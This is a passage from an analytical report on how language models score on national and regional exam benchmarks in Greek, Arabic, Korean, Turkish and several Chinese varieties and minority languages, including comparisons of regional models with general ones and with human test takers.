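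| Llama-3.1-8B | Krikri-8B | GreekMMLU | 53.10% | 63.33% | 10.2 |

Every regional version did better than the model it came from. Yi is a family of models trained on English and Chinese. Developers adapted it to Korean by adding Korean tokens to its vocabulary, then training the 6B model on another 60 billion tokens and the 34B model on another 40 billion. The 34B model's score fell at the first checkpoint, perhaps because the new vocabulary disrupted what it had learned, and then rose steadily.

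By the formula above, the extra training of Yi-34B took about 8 × 10²¹ operations, less than two-thirds of the total for Polyglot-Ko-12.8B. The resulting model scored 50%, compared with 29% for Polyglot-Ko. Most of the computation behind the higher score went into Yi's original training, which someone else had already done.

Even these pairs do not prove that the language of the added text caused the gain, because the regional versions also had more training overall. None of these comparisons included a control in which Yi was trained on another 40 billion tokens of English. English text would probably not have helped as much on Korean exams, but some of the gain may come from extra training of any kind.

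A new general model can quickly overtake an adapted one. In Yüksel and colleagues' tests on TurkishMMLU, two chat versions of Trendyol-LLM 7B scored 34.1% and 38.0%, well above the 22.3% of the base Llama-2 7B, but Llama-3 8B scored 46.2% with no special training in Turkish. On GreekMMLU, Llama-3.1-8B scored almost 18 points higher than Llama-2 7B, while the Greek training that turned Llama-3.1-8B into Krikri added 10. Local training still improves the newer model, but developers have to repeat it for each generation to keep the advantage.

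### Greek results from 2026

In one of the broadest comparisons, Zhang and colleagues tested over 80 models on GreekMMLU. The zero-shot scores below are for models tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Focus | GreekMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General, closed | 93.16% |
| GPT-5.2 | General, closed | 87.75% |
| GPT-4o | General, closed | 86.81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General, open | 79.70% |
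| Llama-3.3-70B | General, open | 79.65% |
| Gemma-3-27B | General, open | 79.41% |
| Gemma-3-12B | General, open | 75.31% |
| EuroLLM-22B | European languages, open | 72.18% |
| EuroLLM-9B | European languages, open | 68.48% |
| Krikri-8B | Greek, open | 66.47% |
| Gemma-3-4B | General, open | 62.24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General, open | 60.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General, open | 59.56% |

Krikri beats its tuned Llama counterpart by 7 points, less than the 10 points between the base versions. Google's Gemma-3-12B, which is only about 50% larger than Krikri, scores almost 9 points higher. The comparison includes no Greek-adapted model the size of Qwen2.5-72B, so it doesn't show how much Greek training would add to a model of that size.

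EuroLLM-9B, trained for European languages in general, scores slightly higher than Krikri. Focusing on a group of languages may therefore work about as well as focusing on one, but the models also differ in architecture and data.

Models adapted to Greek or to European languages did not always beat general ones of comparable size, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that they consistently do. The base version of GLM-4-9B, a general Chinese model, scored 64.98%, ahead of the 63.33% for Krikri's base version. Among the tuned versions, Krikri leads by about two points. General models of the same size differ a lot from each other, so the measured benefit of regional training depends on which one is used for comparison. Krikri's advantage over the Llama model it was built on is better evidence of that benefit than its rank among all the 8B models.

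The authors suggest that closed models do better partly because they have seen more Greek. That is plausible, but the companies do not publish enough about their training data to check it. The open and closed models were also scored using different methods.

### Newer Arabic and Korean models

By late 2026, the large Arabic and general models were level on ArabicMMLU. *Jais 3* (2026) presents six open models from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models and its partners, with results for rival models of similar size:

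| Regional model | ArabicMMLU | General model | ArabicMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-3-375B | 89.08% | Qwen3.5-397B | 89.10% |
| Jais-3-3.7B | 83.29% | Qwen3.5-4B | 75.22% |

The Arabic model leads by 8 points at the small size, and its developers also report their largest margins at small sizes across their Arabic tests. A large general model can store much of the knowledge tested in an Arabic exam, whereas a small one has to leave more out, and local training probably helps it keep more of the Arabic material. But the large models also have less room to improve, which would shrink the gap anyway. In the older Korean results, where scores were far from the maximum, Yi-34B gained slightly more from local training than Yi-6B did.

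The small model may matter more in practice, because someone who wants an Arabic assistant on a phone or a cheap server cannot use a 400-billion-parameter model. An 8-point gain for the small model means a third fewer wrong answers.

Jais 3 also shows how much work local training now involves. Its developers started from K2 Horizon, a family of open models for which Arabic was already the second-largest of 17 languages in the multilingual part of the training text. They continued training on Arabic and English, tuned the models on instructions and applied reinforcement learning. Average scores on their Arabic tests rose by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model. There was far too little natural Arabic text to fill the training budget, so it supplied only about 19% of the continued training data, while translated and synthetic Arabic supplied about 38%. The gain therefore reflects the whole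 new round of training, not just the added native Arabic text.

In results from January 2026, two Korean models lead Wizwand's *Text-to-Text on KMMLU Korean*, a page that collects published scores. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 75.2% and HyperCLOVA X 32B Think scored 71.3%. The general model Qwen3-VL 32B-Thinking scored only 47.4%, less than Qwen-72B scored two years earlier. It seems unlikely that Qwen models had become worse at Korean exams. The newer model's smaller size, a different prompt or a scoring program that failed to find its answers could all have lowered the score, so EXAONE's 28-point lead is weak evidence that Korean training helps.

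The order reversed on KMMLU-Pro, the newer test built from Korean professional licensing exams. Wizwand's *Knowledge on KMMLU-Pro* lists the general models Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 at about 71%, ahead of the Korean models K-EXAONE at 63.5% and A.X K1 at 60.3%. The gap closed later in 2026. The model card *Solar Open2 250B* reports that the Korean company Upstage's new model scored 78.4%, between DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 78.9% and GPT-5.4 mini at 78.1%. Upstage's previous model had scored 64.0%, but it was less than half the size, so the improvement cannot be attributed to Korean training alone.

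### The HELM Arabic leaderboard

Developers of regional models usually publish these scores themselves, and they choose the rival models and the settings. An outside ranking that tests every model the same way avoids part of that problem. Mai, Taleb and Elhagry published such a ranking, *HELM Arabic*, in December 2025 as part of Stanford's evaluation project.

It averages seven tests. ArabicMMLU and the Arabic part of EXAMS (a collection of high-school questions) are native exam benchmarks. The others are a grammar test, a safety test, a test of answering from a supplied passage, a set of multiple-choice questions from older language datasets, and a human translation of MMLU. The team drew at most 1,000 random questions from each subset, gave the models no solved examples, and labelled the options with Arabic letters. They turned off reasoning where possible and left out models that always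 reason.

LLM-X, a closed model from Arabic.AI, came first overall and on every test except ArabicMMLU. The best open model was the general Qwen3 235B, with an average of 0.786 out of 1. Four open general models made the top ten. The open Arabic models AceGPT-v2, ALLaM, Jais and SILMA did worse than the other groups.

The top-scoring model, LLM-X, may itself be a regional model. Mai and colleagues group it with the closed multilingual models, but Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard* describes it as trained specifically for Arabic. The open Arabic models in the ranking were also old. The most recent family dated from October 2024, and the ranking did not include Jais 2, which came out in December 2025. The effects of age and language focus are therefore almost impossible to separate in these results.

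Labelling the answer options with Arabic letters should, if anything, have helped the regional models. When Koto and colleagues compared prompts for ArabicMMLU, Jais-chat and AceGPT-chat did best with Arabic labels. The successors to these two models still trailed, so an unsuitable prompt is less likely to explain their low rank.

Arabic.AI helped build the leaderboard that its own model leads. Stanford published all prompts and responses, so others can check the scoring. In June 2026 the team disclosed that its program had left out the passages that some questions in ArabicMMLU and the grammar test refer to. Correcting this changed some scores slightly.

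*HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026), a follow-up on business tasks, had a similar outcome. LLM-X led with 0.826, and the best open general model, Gemma 4 31B, came third with 0.738, ahead of all the open Arabic models. The follow-up again excluded models whose reasoning cannot be turned off, such as Gemini 3, so both rankings compare models under a restriction that many users would not impose.

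*Jais 3*, by contrast, lets models reason and write freely, then has another language model identify and grade the final answer. The paper argues that comparing the probabilities of answer options does not suit models that reason before they answer. Letting models reason first seems right for measuring what a current model can do, but the resulting scores are not interchangeable with HELM Arabic's, even on the same ArabicMMLU questions.

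### How prompts can reverse a ranking

TurkishMMLU has an example of a regional model that wins or loses depending on the prompt. Yüksel and colleagues tested one of the Trendyol chat models and Google's general Gemma 7B with and without five solved examples:

| Model | Zero-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Trendyol-LLM 7B chat | 33.3% | 34.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 23.1% | 43.6% |

The Turkish model leads Gemma by 10 points without examples but trails it by almost as much with five examples. Gemma evidently needed the examples to answer well, since its zero-shot score is only 3 points above chance. Both settings are reasonable, because zero-shot testing is closer to how people use a chatbot and the five-shot result is probably a better measure of Gemma's knowledge.

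The other Trendyol chat model trailed Llama-3 8B by 8 points when both gave direct answers, but by only half a point when chain-of-thought prompting had them write out their reasoning, because Llama's score fell from 46.2% to 28.2%.

A more extreme case is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 25.0% with the ordinary five-shot prompt and 70.1% with chain-of-thought. Yüksel and colleagues explain that, with the ordinary prompt, the model wrote out solutions to the five solved examples before it reached the actual question, and it ran into the length limit. Without this explanation, a reader might have concluded that one of Google's best models at the time knew less than a small Turkish one.

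### Which tests are close to saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest attainable mark that the test can no longer distinguish between them. That mark is below 100% if the answer key contains errors. The scores below are among the highest published for each test, but their dates vary widely.

| Benchmark | High score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreekMMLU | 93.16% | Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 |
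| ArabicMMLU | 89.31% | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | November 2026 |
| TurkishMMLU | 88.2% | GPT-4o, with chain-of-thought | 2024 |
| KMMLU-Pro | 78.9% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 |
| KMMLU | 75.2% | EXAONE 4.0 32B | January 2026 |

ArabicMMLU now barely separates the leading models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Qwen3.5-397B and Jais-3-375B score within a quarter of a point of each other. With 14,575 questions, a score of 89% has a 95% confidence interval of about half a point either way, so the order of the three means little. Koto and colleagues checked 100 questions and put the highest meaningful score at 96%. That small sample leaves an uncertainty of about 4 points, so the true limit could be close to what these models have reached. The limit is probably higher for the version of the test used in *Jais 3*, because the model's developers removed questions they judged faulty.

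Scores on GreekMMLU are nearer to the maximum, but they still differ clearly between the closed models in the table. Gemini 3 Flash makes 44% fewer errors than GPT-5.2, a difference much too large for sampling error to explain on a test of nearly 17,000 questions. Later models can improve on the best score in the table by at most 7 points.

The TurkishMMLU score is over two years old. GPT-6 Astra's 93.7% on Bayram's five-option Turkish questions suggests that current models would also score close to the maximum on TurkishMMLU, though the questions differ. Current performance on CMMLU is harder to judge. Researchers still used the benchmark in March 2025, for example in *Developing and Utilizing a Large-Scale Cantonese Dataset for Multi-Tasking* (2025), but GPT-4's 70.95% dates from July 2023 and is very weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would score.

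The two Korean tests seem to have the most room for higher scores, perhaps partly because KMMLU's developers selected questions that human candidates often got wrong. But the strongest general models of late 2026 would probably score higher on both, since the model with 75.2% has only 32 billion parameters and the KMMLU-Pro comparison used smaller commercial models such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

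## Questions that need local knowledge, and countries that share a language

A model can do well on a national exam benchmark and still know little about the country, because many questions cover subjects such as physics or refrigeration that are much the same everywhere. The number of questions that need local knowledge, and how models do on them, therefore matter.

### How much of a national exam is national

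Son and colleagues drew ten random questions from each of KMMLU's 45 subjects, and two of the researchers judged whether each question required knowledge of Korea. They found that 20.4% of the 450 questions did. A model that answered every other question correctly and guessed on these would score about 85%, well above the top score of 75.2% in the January 2026 results.

Questions that need Korean knowledge cover technical subjects as well as history and culture. One in civil engineering asks how far the outer wall of an apartment building must be from a road, and one in gas technology asks what caused a gas explosion in Daegu. Keyword searches probably miss many questions like these. If a fifth of the test set needs Korean knowledge, that would be about 7,000 questions, but the separate subset on Korean knowledge, which began with a keyword search, has only 1,305.

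Other teams counted local content by subject. CMMLU's builders labelled 16 of their 67 subjects as specific to China, because those subjects do not exist elsewhere or their answers might differ there. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced HKMMLU, a test for Hong Kong with 26,698 questions. It covers 66 subjects, and 23 of them are about Hong Kong, including its law and party politics.

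| Benchmark | What the builders counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | Sampled questions that need Korean knowledge | 20.4% |
| CMMLU | Subjects specific to China | 24% |
| IndoMMLU | Questions on local languages and cultures | 25% |
| HKMMLU | Questions in subjects specific to Hong Kong | 56% |
| ArabicMMLU | Questions in subjects that often have Arabic-specific content | 57.7% |

Only the Korean figure comes from reading individual questions, so it can't be compared directly with the Arabic figure, which is almost three times as high. The count also depends on which subjects a team includes. When Koto and colleagues compared Arab countries, they used a narrower list of history, geography, civics, political science, law and driving tests. Those subjects have 4,343 questions with a known country, or 30% of ArabicMMLU.

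### Where regional models have an advantage

On CMMLU, GPT-4 beat the much smaller Baichuan2-13B in most subjects, but Baichuan2 won in eight. Six of the eight were specific to China, and the other two, arts and philosophy, contain a lot of Chinese material. If the eight wins had fallen on subjects at random, the chance of six or more being China-specific would have been about 1 in 600. Chinese training seems to have helped with Chinese content, although GPT-4 did at least as well as Baichuan2 in the other ten China-specific subjects.

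The Korean results show a similar pattern. GPT-4 led HyperCLOVA X by 9 points in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) but by only 4 in the humanities and social sciences. In Korean history, HyperCLOVA X scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 35%. Both scores are low, at 25% and 13% after correction for chance. If Korean history has only about 100 test questions, the minimum for a KMMLU subject, HyperCLOVA X's lead could be due to sampling error.

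GreekMMLU allows a cleaner comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B and its Greek-trained version, Krikri-8B. In Zhang and colleagues' zero-shot results, the tuned version of Krikri beats the tuned Llama by 6 points in STEM and by 10 in subjects specific to Greece. Better Greek or extra training of any kind could explain the STEM gain, but the additional 4 points suggest that Krikri also learned something about Greece.

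### Reasoning about facts the model may not know

Chain-of-thought prompting should help with a physics problem, but it is less obvious how it would help someone remember a date in Korean history. Son and colleagues tried it on KMMLU-Hard, the set of questions that had defeated earlier models. The table compares two of their four subject groups:

| Model | Applied science, direct answer | Applied science, chain-of-thought | Humanities and social sciences, direct answer | Humanities and social sciences, chain-of-thought |
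|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X | 14.58% | 24.83% | 20.62% | 30.21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28.25% | 34.84% | 33.37% | 19.68% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.00% | 23.67% | 19.74% | 15.35% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 24.25% | 18.67% | 18.52% | 16.50% |

GPT-4 Turbo gained almost 7 points in applied science but lost almost 14 in the humanities and social sciences, while HyperCLOVA X gained about 10 in both areas. Son and colleagues suspect that models trained mainly on other languages write faulty explanations when a question depends on Korean context.

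This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The humanities group also contains accounting and management, much of which is not specific to Korea. GPT-4 Turbo lost another 10 points in the "other" group, which includes food processing and agriculture. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 19.68% is also below chance, so some of its replies may have lacked an answer the scoring program could read. On CMMLU, asking the Chinese model Xverse to reason step by step raised the share of unreadable replies by about 20 points. HyperCLOVA X's gain is also weak evidence, because Son and colleagues had used that model both to select the hard questions and to draft the solved examples.

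Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison on HKMMLU with 20 models. When they asked for reasoning without giving an example, the average score rose by 1 point in STEM and fell by 5 points in the humanities. They attribute this to models being unable to reason their way to facts about Hong Kong that they never learned. That would account for the lack of a gain in the humanities but not for the drop, since reasoning shouldn't lower a model's score on facts it never learned. Some models may switch from a correct first guess to a wrong answer while reasoning, or fail to finish with a clear answer.

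The two closed models both scored higher in the humanities when they reasoned first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 4 points there and also improved in the other three subject groups, while GPT-4o's humanities score rose slightly. But DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest overall score, lost 3 points in the humanities, so reasoning first can hurt even a strong model there.

### Are local questions harder for models?

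Zhang and colleagues write that Greek-specific subjects are consistently harder than others, especially for general models. Their own zero-shot scores mostly show the opposite:

| Model | GreekMMLU overall | Greek-specific subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.16% | 95.44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.75% | 92.92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, tuned | 79.65% | 86.94% |
| Krikri-8B, tuned | 66.47% | 74.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 59.56% | 64.75% |
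| Llama-2-7B, base | 35.30% | 32.84% |

Of the 45 models in the main results, 38 scored higher on the Greek-specific subjects than overall. The other seven all scored below 43% overall, and six of them were within 7 percentage points of chance, so they could hardly answer the questions, Greek-specific or not.

The mix of questions probably explains much of this. The Greek-specific score covers history, mythology and traditions. More than a third of its questions come from primary-school history, and only a sixth from history exams at higher levels. Another 29% are labelled "Greek traditions" but cover food safety, baking and kitchen work. In GreekMMLU as a whole, about half the questions come from professional exams, on which models generally do worse. Law counts as a general subject, even though it includes administrative law.

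School level alone can produce such a pattern. Suppose a model answers 90% of primary-school questions and 75% of professional questions correctly, whether or not they are local. If 60% of the local questions are from primary school and the rest are professional, the model scores 84% on them. If only 25% of the general questions are from primary school and the rest are professional, it scores about 79% on those. Even if local content lowered accuracy by 3 points at each level, the model would still score higher on the local questions, at 81%.

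Models generally did worse on CMMLU's China-specific subjects than on its humanities and social sciences, but better than on STEM. How hard the China-specific subjects look therefore depends on how much mathematics and physics is in the comparison. Ancient Chinese was among the hardest subjects for both GPT-4 and Baichuan2, which scored only slightly above chance.

A fairer test would keep the school level and the language the same. IndoMMLU comes close, because schools in West Sumatra teach Minangkabau culture in Indonesian. Koto and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 84.6% in social science and 64.6% in civics on the primary-school questions, but only 38.0% in Minangkabau culture. Some of the culture questions use Minangkabau words, such as the kinship terms *anak pisang* and *induak bako*, so language may still account for part of the gap. But such a large gap on questions written for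 children is good evidence that the model lacked local knowledge.

The difference between Greece and West Sumatra is perhaps unsurprising, since people have written far more about the Muses, in English and many other languages, than about Minangkabau kinship. How much a model could have read about a topic probably predicts difficulty better than whether the topic is local.

### Arabic in eight countries

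A score for "Arabic" covers exams from countries with different laws, curricula and histories. Koto and colleagues broke down the results in the potentially local subjects of ArabicMMLU by country:

| Country | Questions | BLOOMZ 7B | AceGPT-chat 13B | Jais-chat 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 2,532 | 45.6% | 51.5% | 59.8% |
| Egypt | 830 | 45.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% |
| Morocco | 314 | 25.9% | 52.7% | 33.1% |
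| Lebanon | 239 | 55.6% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Palestine | 152 | 42.1% | 52.6% | 63.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 128 | 29.7% | 46.9% | 48.4% |
| Kuwait | 111 | 44.1% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| Saudi Arabia | 37 | 32.4% | 54.1% | 56.8% |

Jais-chat's scores range from 33.1% on Moroccan questions to 69.5% on Lebanese ones. The Moroccan questions are all from the humanities and seem to come largely from the bar exam, while the Lebanese ones appear to be driving-test questions, so the gap does not show that the model knows Lebanon twice as well as Morocco. The number of questions per country is also uneven. Jordan supplies 58% of the questions in the table, and Saudi Arabia has so few that its scores are uncertain by about 16 points either way.

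The questions from the Emirates, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia seem to be from driving tests too, which makes these countries easier to compare with Lebanon. Jais-chat scored 21 points lower on the Emirati questions than on the Lebanese ones, even though its developers are based in Abu Dhabi. But the other two models also did much worse on the Emirati questions, so the Emirati driving test may be harder.

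Comparing two models on the same country's questions is safer. Jais-chat beat AceGPT-chat in seven of the eight countries, by 8 points in Jordan, but lost by almost 20 points in Morocco. A Moroccan law firm that chose between them by overall ArabicMMLU score would have picked the model that did far worse on Moroccan questions. The country breakdown does not include Algeria, Iraq or Sudan.

### Hong Kong, Taiwan and the mainland

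CMMLU is a mainland Chinese test written in Simplified characters. Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional characters and have their own laws, schools and vocabulary. Researchers have built separate exam benchmarks for Taiwan, including TMMLU+ and TMLU.

HKMMLU draws on Hong Kong's school exams, university entrance exam and civic quizzes, but 30.6% of its questions, about 8,200, come from TMMLU+, a Taiwanese test. Cao and colleagues chose TMMLU+ questions that were not about Taiwan and converted their characters to the Hong Kong forms, so HKMMLU's overall score mixes knowledge of Hong Kong with general subjects. They also used three language models to turn some open questions into multiple-choice ones.

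DeepSeek-V3 came first on HKMMLU with 74.8%, ahead of GPT-4o at 70.3%. DeepSeek-V3 tended to do better in subjects such as Hong Kong law and current affairs, and GPT-4o in finance and economics.

Llama-3-Taiwan-70B, which its developers tuned on Traditional Chinese text related to Taiwan, scored 67.4%, compared with 59.2% for the ordinary tuned version of Llama-3 70B. Cao and colleagues describe its performance on Hong Kong as poor, but it ranked fourth of 20 models, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its advantage over the ordinary Llama was 14 points in STEM and only 5 in the humanities. Most of the improvement was evidently in general subjects, so training on Taiwanese text does not replace knowledge of Hong Kong.

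The script itself made little difference. When Cao and colleagues used GPT-4o to convert the questions to Simplified Chinese, the average score fell from 57.0% to 56.7%.

They also picked 100 questions from the Hong Kong subjects for a closer comparison. DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.0% on them, 18 points below its overall score, while 24 Hong Kong residents with post-secondary education averaged 57.9%. The questions were evidently hard for locals as well, so the model's lower score doesn't by itself show a serious gap in its local knowledge.

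### Five places with their own Chinese

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RegioZH*, used newly written questions instead of exams. Native speakers from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore wrote 2,607 questions about local expressions. Most describe a conversation and ask which replies show a correct or mistaken understanding of it. In Malaysia and Singapore, for example, 踢球, literally "kick a ball", can mean a cup of the chocolate malt drink Milo. A question can have several right answers, and the model must select exactly the right set to earn the point. Three experts in Chinese linguistics reviewed every question.

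| | Mainland China | Taiwan | Malaysia | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8% | 81.9% | 73.6% | 80.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.0% | 77.6% | 71.9% | 61.5% | 57.7% |
| SEA-LION-v4-27B | 67.7% | 74.2% | 61.5% | 8.5% | 36.9% |
| Average of 11 models | 58.1% | 60.9% | 54.2% | 39.4% | 31.5% |
| People | 85.6% | 83.4% | 78.1% | 81.5% | 79.5% |

The models averaged almost 30 points lower on the Singapore questions than on the Taiwan questions. People scored between 78% and 86% on every set, so the Singapore questions do not seem to be much harder in themselves.

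No model was best in all five places. DeepSeek beat GPT-5.1 by 19 points on the Hong Kong questions but trailed it by 15 on the Singapore ones. SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, trailed GPT-5.1 by 21 points on Singapore, so building a model for a region does not guarantee that it has local knowledge. SEA-LION scored only 8.5% on Hong Kong, which is so low that something about the question format may also have caused errors. Zheng and colleagues found that neither the number of options nor the number of right answers fully explained the differences between regions.

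To find out what went wrong, the researchers asked the Chinese model GLM-4-32B to explain the local terms in the questions. It explained the terms correctly in 69% of the Singapore questions it had answered correctly, but in only 40% of those it had answered wrongly. Unfamiliar terms seem to be a bigger problem in the Singapore questions than in the mainland ones, where GLM explained the terms correctly in about half of the questions it got wrong but still misinterpreted the conversation.

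The models may have had some of the knowledge without using it. Telling a model to act as an expert on the region improved its score in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region. The average gain was about 4 points in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, but only 1 point on the mainland. Structured chain-of-thought prompts, which pointed out the regional cues, helped in only 14 of the 25 combinations, including all five for GPT-5.1. A 4-point gain is small compared with the 48-point gap between the average model and people on the Singapore questions.

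### One country, several languages

The opposite problem arises when a test in a national language is used to represent a whole country. Indonesia has hundreds of languages, and Javanese alone has tens of millions of speakers. IndoMMLU covers eight local languages and their cultures, as well as Minangkabau culture.

GPT-3.5 scored 62.2% on questions about the Indonesian language but only 39.3% on local languages and cultures, where random guessing would score 26.6%. The usual pass mark in Indonesian schools is 65 to 70, and GPT-3.5 failed every local subject at every level. Even on primary-school questions, it scored only 50.0% in Sundanese, 46.1% in Javanese and 32.2% in Balinese.

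The open general model mT0, with 13 billion parameters, did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the local subjects overall and about 10 points better on both Javanese and Sundanese, but 16 points worse in social science. A ranking by overall score would have hidden its strength in the two local languages. These results date from 2023, and current models would probably score much higher, but overall scores can hide such differences in newer models too.

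More recent results are available for minority languages in China. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, introduced CMiLBench, which has 24,663 test items in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. The table gives scores out of 100 on its tasks about the minorities' own languages, cultures and specialised knowledge:

| Model | Tibetan | Mongolian | Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|
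| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.84 | 48.21 | 66.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.50 | 32.18 | 57.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | 36.40 | 16.03 | 58.19 |
| Average of 14 models | 32.12 | 19.92 | 39.10 |

GPT-5.1 scored 81.0% on the mainland questions in RegioZH but 16 out of 100 on Li and colleagues' Mongolian test. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but they leave little doubt that a good score in Chinese doesn't show how well a model handles China's other languages. Li and colleagues also found that models scored higher in languages with more text in two large public collections, though three languages are too few to show much. Their Mongolian items use the traditional script, whereas the country of Mongolia mostly uses Cyrillic, so the scores may not hold for Mongolian speakers there.

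About 57% of CMiLBench is translated from Chinese benchmarks, including CMMLU, and 32% comes from local materials such as official language tests and texts on history, folklore and traditional medicine. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the knowledge tasks based on local materials than on the translated ones. Part of this gap may come from the format, because some local tasks require a written answer.

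The results may also be biased in Gemini's favour. Li and colleagues used a Gemini model to draft questions and answers from the local texts, which experts then corrected, and Gemini 3 Flash was one of two graders of the written answers. The other grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the models in the same order, which makes biased grading less likely, but the questions themselves may still suit a Gemini model.

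An earlier Tibetan benchmark, TLUE, consists entirely of translations from CMMLU and a Chinese safety test. It can measure how well a model handles Tibetan text, but little of what the model knows about Tibetan culture. Li and colleagues left Zhuang, another of China's minority languages, out of CMiLBench because they could not get enough good data.

### The language people actually speak

Exams almost always use the standard written language. Koto and colleagues limited ArabicMMLU to Modern Standard Arabic, the language of schools and news, although people across the Arab world speak dialects at home. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GreekMMLU has little dialect or colloquial Greek. A model could therefore score very well on either test and still misunderstand users who write in dialect or colloquial language.

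The language people speak can differ greatly from the language of exams. People in Hong Kong speak Cantonese, but formal writing there follows a standard based on Mandarin. Cao and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with residents on 100 local questions. The model matched residents on the questions in standard Chinese but scored about 4 points lower on those in Cantonese (59.2% against 63.4%). With so few questions, this difference could easily be chance.

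Cao and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a much larger set of translation tasks, scoring how closely the models' translations matched reference sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. The 20 models averaged 61.1 from Cantonese into Mandarin and 36.5 in the other direction. GPT-4o scored 71.1 and 41.1 respectively. Multiple-choice exams would miss most of this weakness because they only require a model to read.

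RegioZH also suggests why the script made so little difference on HKMMLU. Scores dropped substantially when Zheng and colleagues converted RegioZH's Hong Kong questions to Simplified characters. Those questions are largely in written Cantonese, which differs from standard Chinese in vocabulary and grammar, and the Traditional characters may have helped the models recognise it. HKMMLU's exam questions are mostly in standard Chinese, which models can process in either script.

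Zheng and colleagues found that models did better on questions about law, health care and government services, which have fairly standard vocabulary, than on questions about food, social life and transport. School and licensing exams concentrate on the first kind of topic, so they probably overstate how well a model would follow everyday conversation.

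## Comparisons with human exam takers

People have sat most of the exams behind these benchmarks, and some of their results are public. These results and the official pass marks help readers interpret a model's score, since 75% could be far above the average candidate's score or too low to pass.

### Average candidates and experts

Son and colleagues found human results for most of KMMLU's source exams, with a mean accuracy of 62.6%. They report that most licensing exams have a pass mark of 80% and that the passing score on the civil service aptitude test averaged 83.7% over five years. They therefore treat 80% on KMMLU as the level of a minimally qualified expert and expect the best experts to score close to 100%.

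These figures describe whole exams, but KMMLU's test set contains the questions that candidates most often got wrong. Candidates must have averaged less than 62.6% on those questions, and experts would also score lower on them than on a whole exam. For example, someone who just passes an exam with 80% might answer 95% of the easier half correctly and 65% of the harder half. They would score 65% on a test drawn only from the harder half. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 75.2% on KMMLU, may therefore already do better on it than some licence holders would.

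Son and colleagues warn against comparing models directly with the human average because the candidates' expertise varied so much between exams. The average also includes people who failed. If most of the exams require 80% for a licence, the average candidate scored well below the passing mark.

### How often Turkish students get a question right

TurkishMMLU has human data for individual questions, the success rates from the ministry's practice platform, which Yüksel and colleagues call correctness ratios. These ratios are surprisingly low. A question counts as hard if its ratio is below 28%, which is equivalent to 10% after correction for chance. A wrong answer on a practice site has no penalty, so some students probably guess to see the solution. The ratios are therefore a poor estimate of what a well-prepared student would score, but they still help show which questions are harder.

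With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o answered 96.1% of the easy questions correctly, 88.0% of the medium ones and 80.1% of the hard ones. It was far more accurate than the students even on the hard questions.

Yüksel and colleagues measured how far models and students find the same questions hard by correlating the share of students who answered each question correctly with whether a model did. The correlations for the 16 models ranged from 0.13 to 0.29, and all were statistically significant. Even a model that found exactly the same questions hard as students could not reach a correlation of 1, because its answer to each question is scored only as right or wrong. But the values are low enough that models and students probably often struggle with different questions.

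The ratios also show differences between models that are not visible in an average. Gemini 1.5 Pro trailed GPT-4 Turbo by about 6 points on the easy and medium questions but by 17 on the hard ones.

### Pass marks in Indonesia and Korea

IndoMMLU (Koto et al., 2023) provided an early comparison with pass marks, though its results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 scored 53.2% overall. It reached the usual Indonesian pass mark only at primary-school level, and even there it did not pass in the local languages. None of the other models tested passed at any level, and the researchers did not yet have access to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API.

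KMMLU-Pro is much closer to how people earn a qualification, because it applies official pass rules to individual exams. *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro* describes its 2,822 questions, which come from exams for 14 professions that legally require a licence. The team, mostly from LG AI Research, downloaded exam papers from government websites and had GPT-4o extract the text, which 23 annotators then checked. For four of the licences, including those for physicians and lawyers, the team used existing datasets. It included only the most recent exams and plans to replace them every year.

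Twelve of the licences require at least 40% in every subject and an average of at least 60%. These thresholds are well below the 80% that Son and colleagues give for most licensing exams, but the two benchmarks draw on largely different exams. Judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents, need only 40% in each subject. The bar exam passes a certain share of the top candidates, so the team used the exam's usual cut-off of about 54.2%.

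| Licence | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | o1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 92.67% | 96.67% | 92.67% |
| Pharmacist | 93.36% | 94.10% | 92.99% |
| Dentist | 84.09% | 88.39% | 81.29% |
| Public accountant | 78.85% | 75.48% | 66.83% |
| Patent attorney | 74.31% | 65.14% | 57.80% |
| Lawyer | 56.00% | 49.33% | 38.00% |
| Judicial scrivener | 50.00% | 54.55% | 45.45% |
| **All 14 exams** | 77.70% | 78.09% | 71.33% |
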